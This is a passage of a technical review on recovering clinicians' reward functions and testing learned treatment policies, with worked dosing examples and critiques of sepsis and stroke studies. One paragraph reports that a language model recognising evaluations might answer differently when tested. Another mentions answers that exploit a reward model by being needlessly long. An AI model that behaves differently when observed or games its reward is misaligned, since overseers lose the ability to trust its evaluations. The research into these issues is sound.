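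Lim and Lee report that the resulting policy had a favourable effect on aPTT. However, they considered aPTT too narrow an indicator, and testing the reward on it alone cannot show whether the network captured the other concerns. Such a network removes the risk of omitting a recorded measurement, but it produces no weights that a clinician could inspect.

A sensible compromise would be to fit the same records with several plausible lists of measurements or components and report which weights keep their sign and order. None of the three studies that name theirs (on ventilation, low blood pressure and antibiotics) does this for its clinical reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez come closest, but they repeated the fit with different training runs, not different lists.

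### Would another hospital give the same weights?

The studies of ventilation, vasopressors, antibiotics and heparin all use records from one hospital, as do the MIMIC-IV studies by Bovenzi and colleagues and by Benac and colleagues. A weight that recurs across these studies could reflect that hospital's practices, its patients or the way it stores data. The cancer screening study used other sources, but its two datasets concern different diseases, so the rewards inferred from one cannot be used to confirm those inferred from the other.

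None of the clinical studies on ventilation, vasopressors or antibiotics reports recovering the same weight from a second hospital's data. Jeong and colleagues have the data such a test needs, from two hospital systems treating the same disease, but their stated aim is to compare policies between groups of patients. Their two datasets also differ in ways that could change the weights. The MIMIC-IV records cover intensive care around the onset of sepsis, whereas the Mass General Brigham records can begin when a patient arrives in the emergency department. One dataset uses creatinine to measure kidney function and the other uses an estimated filtration rate.

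A fair replication would use the same objectives, units, step length and discount factor in both hospitals, and would report the uncertainty of each weight. In the treatment example, data from 100 patients determine the ratio of the two weights to within about 0.2. Two hospitals with identical clinicians and 100 patients each could therefore produce ratios nearly 0.3 apart by chance. The published clinical weights have no uncertainty intervals, so if a second hospital's weights differed, it would be hard to tell whether its clinicians had different priorities.

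## Testing the recovered reward

A policy can match an expert's choices closely even if the reward behind it is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the program learns that A is best, C is second and B is worst. It still chooses A, so its behaviour looks right. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses C, the outcome the user likes least. In the treatment example, a clinician who always gives the moderate dose provides no evidence about whether the high dose or waiting comes second, which matters when the hospital runs out of the moderate dose.

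Gleave and colleagues saw the same thing with AIRL on the maze task that Fu and colleagues had used. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (−5.2), but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27 and −31. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the rewards were accurate only near the original policy's behaviour, a problem Fu and colleagues had warned of. After the wall moved, a policy trained on the state-only reward scored −23, compared with −6.6 for one trained on the true reward. The state-only reward had almost matched the true one in Fu and colleagues' own test, so their success may depend on details of the training.

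The usual way to test a recovered reward is to train a new policy on it. A bad result is hard to interpret, because the reward may be wrong or the training may have failed to optimise a good reward.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly. Their Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC distance, ignores differences that never affect the best policy. It has three steps:

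1. Remove any potential shaping from both rewards.
2. Choose a set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over it. A correlation ignores constants and positive changes of scale.
3. Convert the correlation to a distance, D = √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

The first step replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

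R(s, a, s′) + γ E[R(s′, A, S′)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γ E[R(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently at random. Suppose a reward consists only of shaping, with a potential of 10 for a stable patient and 0 for an ill one, γ is 0.9, and the two states are equally common. An ill patient who becomes stable earns 0.9 × 10 = 9. The three corrections are −4.95, −4.5 and +0.45, so the adjusted reward is 0, as it should be.

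The treatment example has only one decision, so there is no shaping to remove. With weights of 0.5 on circulation and harm, the rewards for waiting, the moderate dose and the high dose are (0, 2, 1). A second analyst who reports (5, 9, 7) has doubled these and added 5, so ρ is 1 and the distance is 0. A third analyst reports (0, 1, 2). Subtracting the averages leaves (−1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1), and if the three options count equally,

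ρ = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5 and D = √(0.5/2) = 0.5

The reward (1, 2, 0) is also 0.5 away from the first, although the moderate dose is best under both. EPIC compares rewards across all the options, so it does not show whether two rewards have the same best option.

Two rewards can be a small distance apart and still differ on which treatment is best. With a weight of 1 on circulation, harm weights of 1 and 0.6 give rewards that are 0.22 apart for the usual patient, and the moderate dose is best under both. For the patient with failing kidneys, the rewards are only 0.13 apart, but waiting is best under the first and the moderate dose is best under the second. The distance is small because the high dose scores far below the other two options under both rewards. Choosing wrongly between waiting and the moderate dose loses 2 points, compared with 16 for choosing the high dose.

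The result also depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a single spot in the maze, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that spot and an expert almost never does, so Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 over random moves and nearly zero over expert moves. A mixture of the two did reach the spot, and the distance rose to 0.40. A policy trained on Mirage failed badly. An analyst using hospital records could similarly miss a large error in the reward for a treatment that clinicians hardly ever give.

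Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the value lost by following the policy that is best for the wrong reward. The limit is

16K × (size of the true reward) × D / (1 − γ)

where K grows if the coverage distribution neglects transitions that the best policies make. Covering all transitions equally in a model with 100 states and 3 treatments could make K as large as 30,000, so the guarantee would mean little unless D were minute. The measurements are more encouraging. In the maze, rewards learned from numerical labels and from comparisons were 0.04 and 0.07 from the truth and produced near-expert policies, while the two AIRL rewards were 0.57 and 0.78 away.

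### Accounting for what can happen

EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot occur. For patients, these could include a recovery from deep shock within minutes or a fall in age. The data used to learn a reward contain no such transitions, so the learned reward may return almost any number for them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) instead draws the next states from a model of the environment. Its Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses the same correlation as EPIC after a similar adjustment for shaping.

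One test compared the reward distances EPIC and DARD on a simulated robot arm, using one reward learned from numerical labels and another from comparisons. The policy trained on the label-based reward scored 82, the same as one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on the comparison-based reward scored 33. EPIC put the comparison-based reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), whereas DARD correctly put the label-based reward closer (0.050 against 0.064). But the DARD values differ little given how much worse the second policy did, so they are better for ranking rewards than for predicting how much performance a policy will lose.

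DARD assumes transitions will stay much the same after testing, so it may miss errors that would matter under new conditions. Wulfe and colleagues also found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, because noise dominates the comparison. Clinical models with short time steps could have this problem. In the ventilation study, for instance, a patient's condition would seldom change much in the ten minutes between decisions.

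Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that also ignore redistribution of reward between an action's possible results. Unlike EPIC, STARC therefore treats a reward of 4 for a cure and −4 for a failure as no reward at all when the drug cures half the patients. One version first computes

c(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random, and S′ is the next state. It then divides the results by their overall length and measures the distance between the two sets of numbers.

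In the treatment example, a random policy has a value of 1 under both (0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 2). Subtracting 1 and dividing by √2 gives (−0.71, 0.71, 0) and (−0.71, 0, 0.71), which are 1 apart. Dividing this by the largest possible distance, 2, gives 0.5, which matches the EPIC value.

STARC has a stronger theoretical basis than the earlier measures. Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. A small distance limits regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees that some choice of policies would produce substantial regret. EPIC provides no such lower bound on regret, because two rewards can have a nonzero EPIC distance and still rank all policies identically.

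The experiment compared 223 distance measures on random problems with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of rewards. The table shows how strongly each original measure and its matching STARC version correlated with regret.

| Distance | Differences it is designed to ignore | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, constants and scale | 0.778 |
| DARD | The same, using realistic next states | 0.782 |
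| STARC | The same, plus redistribution | 0.856 |

Measuring length in another way raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. Such choices can matter more than the choice of method, since one unsuitable combination reduced the correlation for EPIC's adjustment to 0.052. Skalse and colleagues call their experiments indicative rather than conclusive. On a simulated robot arm, they had to estimate the distance from samples. Their estimate was 0.90 for a reward that differed from the true one only by shaping, which should have been at distance 0, and 1.71 for an exactly opposite reward. The estimates were in the right order, but an analyst could not have used them to decide whether a reward was good enough.

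Validating a recovered reward with any of the three distances requires the true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. No hospital has it. A small distance in simulation is therefore evidence for a method, but it cannot confirm that the method recovers what a group of clinicians wanted.

### Training a new policy on the finished reward

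AIRL's finished rewards fail in a way that McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call a relearning failure in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. To test for it, they freeze a learned reward, train a new policy on it from a random start, and score that policy on the true reward. They argue that a method whose reward fails this test has learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid.

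They learned rewards from simulated pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations. A program compared behaviour generated by a first policy, the sampler. They used the program's answers to improve the reward, then trained the sampler on the improved reward. On the running task Half-Cheetah, they varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of comparison but kept the number of comparisons the same. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward.

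More training improved the sampler but made the new policies worse. McKinney and colleagues think this is because a well-trained sampler mostly behaves well, so the comparisons contain little about poor behaviour or how to improve it. A new policy starts out behaving poorly, so it would get bad guidance. They did not see this effect of extra training in small problems with a fixed list of states, so it may not be general.

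A second experiment used two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The sampler spent most of its time there, and the learned reward sometimes gave high values to places in the outer room that the sampler had rarely visited. Some new policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. With the average of five separately trained rewards, every new policy did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves had hardly changed, so evaluating only the samplers would have missed the benefit.

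Records of competent care have the same gap, because they contain few examples of very bad treatment. A hospital could still run part of this test without the true reward, by training a new policy on the recovered reward in a model of patients and checking whether its choices resemble the clinicians'. If the choices differ, the reward or the patient model needs work. A match would show that the reward is sufficient to reproduce the clinicians' behaviour, but many wrong rewards would also be sufficient.

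### Tests without a true reward

An analyst can first check how well the recovered reward predicts new choices by computing the held-out likelihood, which is the average log-probability that the fitted model assigns to decisions left out of the fitting. Leaving out whole patients or whole clinicians is better than leaving out single decisions, because neighbouring decisions about one patient are too similar to provide a real test.

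For the clinician with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, a model with the right weights would average a log-likelihood of −0.83 per patient, compared with −1.02 for a model that includes circulation but omits harm and −1.10 for random guessing. Over 100 patients, the records would be over 100 million times as probable under the full model as under the one that omits harm. Simple agreement is much less informative. The moderate dose has the highest reward and the clinician chooses it 67% of the time, so the full model's top choice matches the clinician's no more often than a rule that ignores the objectives and always gives the moderate dose.

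However, held-out likelihood tests only the predicted choices, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices. For example, the model fitted to the clinician who underestimates the drug's harm by half would pass this test on any number of new patients, although its harm weight is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The analyst next checks stability by refitting the reward to different random samples of patients, and with different plausible lists of objectives, to see which conclusions hold. EPIC can compare two recovered rewards without the true one. In the treatment example, the reward fitted without the harm objective is at an EPIC distance of 0.37 from the reward fitted with both objectives, from which the analyst would learn that the result depends on the list.

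Gleave and colleagues also suggest using the distance to group rewards learned by different methods or from different data. They expect a larger group to be more likely to be correct. That seems reasonable if the methods make different mistakes. But if all the methods assume that clinicians know the drug's real harm, they will recover the same wrong weight of 0.25.

A third check is to report a range of weights. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *The Alignment Auditor*. They start with a normal distribution for each weight, centred on zero, and update it in rounds as new comparisons arrive. They treat steady narrowing of the distributions as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking, and widening as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model. They also separate uncertainty about the weights from the randomness of individual choices. If an irrelevant keyword is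 added to a prompt, a sound model should show more uncertainty about its weights, while one that has learned a shortcut may show too little.

A narrowing range can be misleading, though, because the approximation treats errors in different weights as independent. Suppose the hospital never stocks the high dose, and each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1. The records can determine only 6w₁ − 2w₂. After 100 patients, the weight on harm should still have a standard deviation of about 0.95, but the approximation would give about 0.15, and this would keep falling with more patients. An analyst should therefore track how errors in the weights are related. Even a range computed exactly would narrow around the wrong value if the clinician misjudged the harm.

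Testing a recovered reward function under changed conditions can reveal errors that the original records cannot. A hospital can best do this when a change makes competing reward functions predict different choices.

The three pairs of weights that fitted the records without the high dose predict that 63%, 24% or 0.2% of patients will get it once it is available. Seeing 5 of the next 20 patients receive it would be about 400 times as probable under the second prediction as under the first, and would practically rule out the third. The analyst should write down the predictions before seeing the new records. A failed prediction could also mean that the clinicians' priorities changed when the dose became available, so it helps to ask them whether they did.

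Finally, an expert can inspect the reward. This may catch an obvious mistake, such as a negative weight on survival, even when the likelihood is good. However, people can often rationalise a result once they have seen it. The doctor who reviewed the reward in the hypotension study, for example, gave a sensible explanation for a blood-pressure cut-off lower than he expected. He may well have been right, but he might have explained a different cut-off equally well.

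A blind test would reduce this risk. The analyst could mix the recovered reward with four altered versions that look equally tidy, and ask several doctors to pick the one that best describes their colleagues' practice. Three doctors guessing independently would all pick the recovered reward less than 1% of the time. Even so, doctors may choose the reward that matches the guidelines over the one that matches what their colleagues do.

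### Language models with a known training reward

Researchers can test reward recovery with language models in a way that they cannot in hospitals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model, often on people's comparisons of answers, and then train the language model to score highly on it without straying too far from its original behaviour. Researchers can hide the reward model, infer a reward from the language model's text, and compare the two. The reward model is only a partial guide to the true reward, because the language model may not have learned to pursue it fully.

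In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) recovered reward functions from two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward. They fitted a weighted sum of the language model's internal features so that non-toxic sentences scored higher than toxic ones, with a double penalty for misordered pairs. On 500 test sentences, the recovered reward classified toxicity correctly 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

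These figures do not directly measure how close the recovered reward is to the true one. Both recovered rewards classified the sentences slightly better than the true reward did, so they must differ from it. The training sentences also came from a pool of 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic examples, so the high accuracy may partly reflect how well the model's features separate the two classes. In a simpler demonstration with single adjectives, the recovered reward had a recall of over 90%, but its rank correlation with the true reward was only 0.40. Without ties, that would mean it ordered about 70% of pairs correctly.

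Joselowitz and colleagues also ran a relearning test, in which they trained language models on the recovered rewards. The table shows the probability of toxic text after this training.

| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Reward recovered from a poorly trained model | 16.5% | 23.6% |

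For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the true one. The larger model is a weak test because even the true reward reduced toxicity by less than two percentage points. When the original training had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified sentences with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. Inferring the reward can therefore reveal that training failed, but it may be impossible to recover the developers' intended goal from such a model.

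The recovered reward was also clearly ambiguous. From 60 rewards saved during one fitting run, Joselowitz and colleagues show eight that had similarly high accuracy but assigned different values to sentences. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly gave non-toxic sentences a high reward. The team considers this ambiguity useful because each reward could represent a different human preference. But all eight came from the same run on the same data, so their differences are not evidence of differences between people. Some of the differences may be harmless changes of scale or an added constant, which EPIC would remove.

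Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a trained language model with the version from before its reinforcement learning. They train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set in which all the others came from the earlier version. If the trained model is soft-optimal relative to the earlier one, the reward is, up to scale,

log(probability of the answer after training / probability before) + a constant for each prompt

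The comparison involves only answers to the same prompt, so it cannot determine that constant.

Beigi and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.89 with the true reward. If these are Pearson correlations, they correspond to EPIC distances of up to 0.23, which is about the distance between the rewards with harm weights of 1 and 0.6. Those weights led to different treatment recommendations for the patient with failing kidneys. Judges also preferred new models trained on the recovered reward to the original trained models between 48% and 52% of the time. This shows that the new models imitated the originals successfully, but Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could produce the same behaviour.

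Their method also makes it easier to check interpretations of the reward. They break the reward into features and look for those that contribute unusually highly to answers already known to exploit it, for instance by being needlessly long. They report that these features identified such answers with over 90% precision. An interpretation is more convincing if it predicts known faults than if it only sounds plausible, but this test requires examples of those faults.

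These studies provide good evidence that inference can recover a useful reward when the behaviour came from a known training process. They are less informative about clinicians, who do not make their choices by optimising a written reward. Bou and colleagues also report that training on their inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, but this result is not independent of Joselowitz and colleagues' because the two groups are largely the same people.

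The inference can fail even for a language model if it behaves differently when tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual identifiability results assume that collecting the data does not affect the policy. If a model recognises evaluations and adapts to them, its answers during evaluation may be consistent with several goals. Clinicians who know a study is recording their prescriptions may also become more cautious, and the recovered weight on harm would then be higher than the weight they give it in ordinary practice.

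## Testing the recovered policy before use

A policy computed from a sound reward can still harm patients, because it also depends on a model of how patients respond to treatment, and that model may be wrong. A hospital therefore has to test the policy as well as the reward. The tests range from comparing the policy's choices with past treatment, which is easy but proves little, to running a randomised trial, which is slow and exposes patients to some risk.

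### Agreement with clinicians

Action agreement is the share of recorded decisions where the policy recommends what the clinician did. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) calls this the model concordance rate. For continuous doses, it counts a match when the two doses are within a set distance of each other.

Agreement measures how closely a policy copies the clinicians, so a policy that improved on their treatment would score lower for each improvement. High agreement is also easy to achieve when most hours need no treatment. If a patient needs a vasopressor in 3 of 18 four-hour periods, a policy that never gives one agrees with the clinicians 83% of the time but leaves the patient untreated in all three periods when the drug is needed.

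Sepsis treatment records are unbalanced. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) divides treatment into 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. The combination with the lowest dose range of both was the most common, at 27.1%, and the rarest accounted for 1.9%. According to the paper, policies learned from such data may recommend too little treatment.

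A policy can agree with clinicians more often than they agree with each other. In the treatment example, if two clinicians each choose the three options 9%, 67% and 24% of the time, they would pick the same option for the same patient about 51% of the time. A policy that always gives the moderate dose would match either of them 67% of the time. *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023) reports a similar pattern in sepsis, where two learned policies each agreed with clinicians about 62.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the clinicians' own policy.

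Agreement between the recovered policy and clinicians is more informative at the steps where a clinician started, stopped or changed a treatment. Doctors can also review the disagreements one by one. But neither check shows whether patients would have done better under the policy.

### Estimating outcomes from past records

Off-policy evaluation tries to answer that question using the outcomes of patients whom clinicians treated under a different policy. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose:

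V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

N is the number of patients, Rₙ is the total reward for patient n, π is the new policy, and π_b is the clinicians' policy. The product covers all of patient n's decisions.

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average circulation score if everyone had received the moderate dose. The 67% of patients who received it each get a weight of 1/0.67, or about 1.49, and the others get a weight of zero. If the patients on the moderate dose averaged 6 points, the estimate is 0.67 × 1.49 × 6 ≈ 6.

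This works only if the analyst has the right probabilities for the clinicians' choices. If the analyst wrongly assumes that clinicians give the moderate dose 80% of the time, the estimate drops to 5.0. As when predicting the results of untried treatments, the records must also include every action the policy recommends and everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

Another approach, fitted Q-evaluation, learns a function Q̂(s, a) that predicts the total reward expected after taking action a and then following the new policy. It adjusts Q̂ until each recorded step satisfies Q̂(s, a) ≈ r + γQ̂(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state, and averages the predictions over the patients' initial states. The estimates vary less than those from importance sampling, but any error in Q̂ carries over to them.

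Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. In the version that Jiang and Li introduced in 2015, the analyst works backwards through each patient's record:

DRₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ(rₜ + γDRₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

V̂(s) is the average of Q̂(s, a) over the new policy's actions, and ρₜ is the ratio π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ). DR is zero after the last step, and the final estimate is the average of DR₀ over all patients.

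The model provides an initial estimate, and the recorded outcomes correct it. If the model predicts 5 points for the moderate dose instead of 6, the correction averages 0.67 × 1.49 × (6 − 5) ≈ 1, which raises the estimate to 6. If the model correctly predicts 6, the correction averages zero even when the analyst has the clinicians' probabilities wrong. Only the model or the probabilities need to be right, but neither can correct for an unrecorded kidney problem that affected both the choice of dose and the outcome.

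### How many patients the estimate uses

A deterministic policy always recommends a single action, so a patient's weight becomes zero at the first disagreement. This quickly eliminates most of a long record. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) describes the usual set-up for sepsis, which runs from 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it and contains 18 decisions in 4-hour steps.

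If agreement at each step is independent with probability 90%, the share of 18-step trajectories that keep any weight is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. At 70% agreement, the share is 0.7¹⁸, or about 0.16%, which leaves about 16 usable patients out of 10,000. At the 62.4% agreement of the learned sepsis policies, about 2 would remain.

Shorter steps make this worse unless the policy agrees with the clinicians more often at each step. To keep 15% of trajectories over 72 hourly decisions, a policy has to agree with the clinicians 97.4% of the time. *MEDR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly steps in three treatment tasks and reports weighted importance sampling scores 60% to 77% higher than the clinicians'. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many patients contributed to them.

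The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σwₙ)² / Σwₙ²

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 when a single patient has nearly all the weight. For example, four patients with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 0 give an effective sample size of 144/102, or about 1.4 patients.

An analyst can get a larger effective sample size by evaluating a mixture of the recovered policy and usual practice. Suppose clinicians choose the recommended action 70% of the time, and the mixture follows the recommendation half the time and usual practice otherwise. The mixture then chooses the recommended action 85% of the time. The average squared ratio at each step is 0.7 × (0.85/0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.5² = 1.107, so over 18 steps the effective sample size is about 1/1.107¹⁸, or 16% of the patients, compared with 0.16% for the deterministic policy.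 The estimate applies only to this mixture, but a mixture may be closer to practice in a hospital where doctors accept only some recommendations.

### A separate value for each objective

The recovered policy maximises the recovered reward, so scoring it by that reward is circular. It should score at least as well as the clinicians on that reward even if the reward is wrong.

Suppose the clinician weighs both objectives at 0.5 but underestimates the drug's harm, so the recovered weight on harm is only 0.2. Under the recovered reward, the high dose scores 2.8 and the moderate dose 2.6, so giving everyone the high dose looks like an improvement. Comparing the scores for each objective separately reveals that the high dose raises circulation from 6 to 8 but triples harm from 2 to 6.

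To report the objectives separately, the analyst replaces the total reward Rₙ in the formulas with the patient's total on one objective, and repeats this for each objective. The importance weights stay the same. Readers can then apply their own objective weights to the separate values. The analyst should also report important outcomes that the recovered reward omits, such as death or kidney injury.

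In *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) tested how much the choice of weights matters, using data from 1,118 intensive-care admissions of ventilated COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands. Their reward combined short-term improvements in breathing with a final part based on death, length of stay and where the patient went after discharge. They trained 69,120 models with six weightings of the two parts and evaluated two policies from each.

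Of the 138,240 policies, 17,182 initially performed well. Roggeveen and colleagues then scored each of these under the other five balances, and 44% failed. One policy that passed still came from a model biased against a particular combination of air pressure and oxygen. The test also did not separate death from length of stay, because both were in the final part of the reward, so a policy could pass by shortening stays while survival got worse.

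### Misleading results in sepsis

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how badly these methods can fail on real patient data. They used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with the usual 4-hour steps and 25 dose combinations, and a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

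The algorithm did this because nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died. Very sick patients had so rarely gone untreated that the data showed no bad outcomes for that option, so the algorithm favoured it. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found the same bias against aggressive treatment. Its method reduces the bias, offers several treatment options and identifies those that are rare in the training data.

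Off-policy evaluation did not reliably expose the problem. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

Unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. The model-based estimate was about 70, compared with about 30 for the clinicians. With a discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score about 51. To reach 70, it would also have to cut the average stay nearly in half.

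One weighted estimator made a policy of never treating anyone look best, because the only patients with any weight left in the estimate were those who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, and they were less ill to begin with. The learned policy seemed to do better than the clinicians' policy under a doubly robust estimator, but that advantage disappeared under an estimator that did not use a model.

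Gottesman and colleagues also examined a popular informal test that plots mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses. A U-shaped curve with its lowest point at zero suggests that patients do best when doctors follow the policy. But a random policy and a policy of never treating produced similar curves. Sicker patients received higher doses and died more often, so any policy that mostly recommends low doses will seem to match the doses that survivors received.

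The survival test that Fang and colleagues used for their sepsis policy has the same weakness. Their procedure also sorts patients by the policy's dose minus the clinician's, from lowest to highest. As written, this selects patients who received much more than the policy recommended, rather than those whose doses matched it most closely. They probably meant the absolute difference.

The policy can also depend on arbitrary choices. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients' measurements into 100 states and repeated the analysis from different random starting points, the recommended treatments matched the original ones only 26% of the time. They advise researchers to inspect the weights, stay close to treatments that clinicians have tried, and ask clinicians to check every stage.

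### When confounding looked like improvement

A large dataset does not remove these problems. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients and based its main analysis on the 44,894 admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of mostly anti-clotting drugs, once in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

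In the first results, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and subtracted this prediction from the reward. The table shows the policy's gain over the doctors, as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167.

| Outcome and reward | Estimated gain | p-value |
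|---|---|---|
| 3 months, standard reward | 0.0069 | 0.048 |
| 3 months, with a penalty for early worsening | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 3 months, predicted disability subtracted | 0.0033 | 0.132 |
| 3 months, predicted disability and early worsening subtracted | 0.0025 | 0.291 |
| 1 year, standard reward | 0.0133 | 0.001 |
| 1 year, predicted disability subtracted | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on the stroke's severity, which also affects treatment. An evaluation can therefore mistake differences in severity for effects of treatment, a problem Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding.

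With exact learning and evaluation, however, the subtraction would not affect how policies compare, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. The estimates did change, which suggests that the fitted models had not fully separated severity from treatment. The one-year comparison shows this most clearly, because its two rewards differ only in whether the prediction is subtracted. The three-month reward also lost its separate terms for death and good recovery when Rhee subtracted the prediction, which could explain part of the change in its estimates.

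The E-value, a conventional check for confounding, would have missed the problem. It is the strength of association that an unrecorded factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The largest three-month gain had a seemingly reassuring E-value of 18.37 but was equivalent to only 0.06 points on the disability scale. Rhee's approximate formula divides the gain by its standard error, so a tiny effect can have a high E-value if the estimate is precise.

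Other evidence points to little or no benefit. The signal from a separate method for estimating treatment effects shrank by 75% after the subtraction, and a direct analysis showed no significant reduction in repeat strokes. Rhee acknowledges that subtracting the prediction could have removed up to 27% of a real benefit, but the three-month gain would still be very small after correcting for this. The result may be specific to these hospitals, where most patients already receive the recommended drugs.

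Rhee proposes six checks:

1. Estimate the policy's value with fitted Q-evaluation. Do not rely on the learning algorithm's own estimate if it is at least twice as large.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the data.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.
4. Subtract the outcome predicted before treatment from the reward and repeat the evaluation.
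5. Compare the result with estimates from other causal methods.
6. Check whether the result holds in different groups of patients.

In the stroke data, the learning algorithm's estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, and the effective sample size was only 0.21%. Rhee found that three widely cited clinical papers did not report the first check. The list is a useful minimum, but its thresholds come from experience with one registry and still need testing on other data.

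### When laboratory tests reveal every outcome

Researchers can sometimes find out what each rejected treatment would have done. For example, doctors usually choose an antibiotic for a urinary infection before the laboratory results are ready. Those results show how the bacteria respond to several antibiotics, including ones the patient did not receive. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) uses these results to evaluate policies without importance weights.

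Their data covered 15,806 samples from women with uncomplicated infections in Boston. They trained policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. The policies chose among four antibiotics. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are first-line drugs, while ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin are second-line drugs that work more often but whose overuse promotes resistance. For each antibiotic, the reward was

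ω × (1 if the antibiotic works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is a first-line drug)

where ω is the weight on effectiveness. By varying ω, Boominathan and colleagues produced a range of policies and reported both outcomes for each. The first three rows of the table show their results. The last three follow from the resistance rates in the test data.

| Policy | Infection resistant to the chosen drug | Second-line drug used |
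|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Learned policy, similar use of second-line drugs | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Learned policy, minimal use of second-line drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |
| Ciprofloxacin for a random 30.4%, nitrofurantoin for the rest | 9.6% | 30.4% |
| Ciprofloxacin for everyone | 6.4% | 100% |

The learned policies beat the doctors on both outcomes, but so does giving everyone nitrofurantoin. The random mixture, which uses no patient information, also achieves about three quarters of the first learned policy's reduction in resistant infections. Most of the improvement therefore comes from changing how often each drug is used rather than from matching drugs to patients. The doctors may have considered factors that the two outcomes leave out, such as poor kidney function, which makes nitrofurantoin unsuitable for some patients.

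The table also shows that a single total can hide a loss on one objective. With ω = 0.95, giving everyone ciprofloxacin scores 0.889, higher than the doctors' 0.870, even though it nearly triples the use of second-line drugs. Giving everyone nitrofurantoin Pareto-dominates the doctors' choices, so an analyst inferring their trade-off from these two objectives would have to assume that the doctors made mistakes or that an objective is missing.

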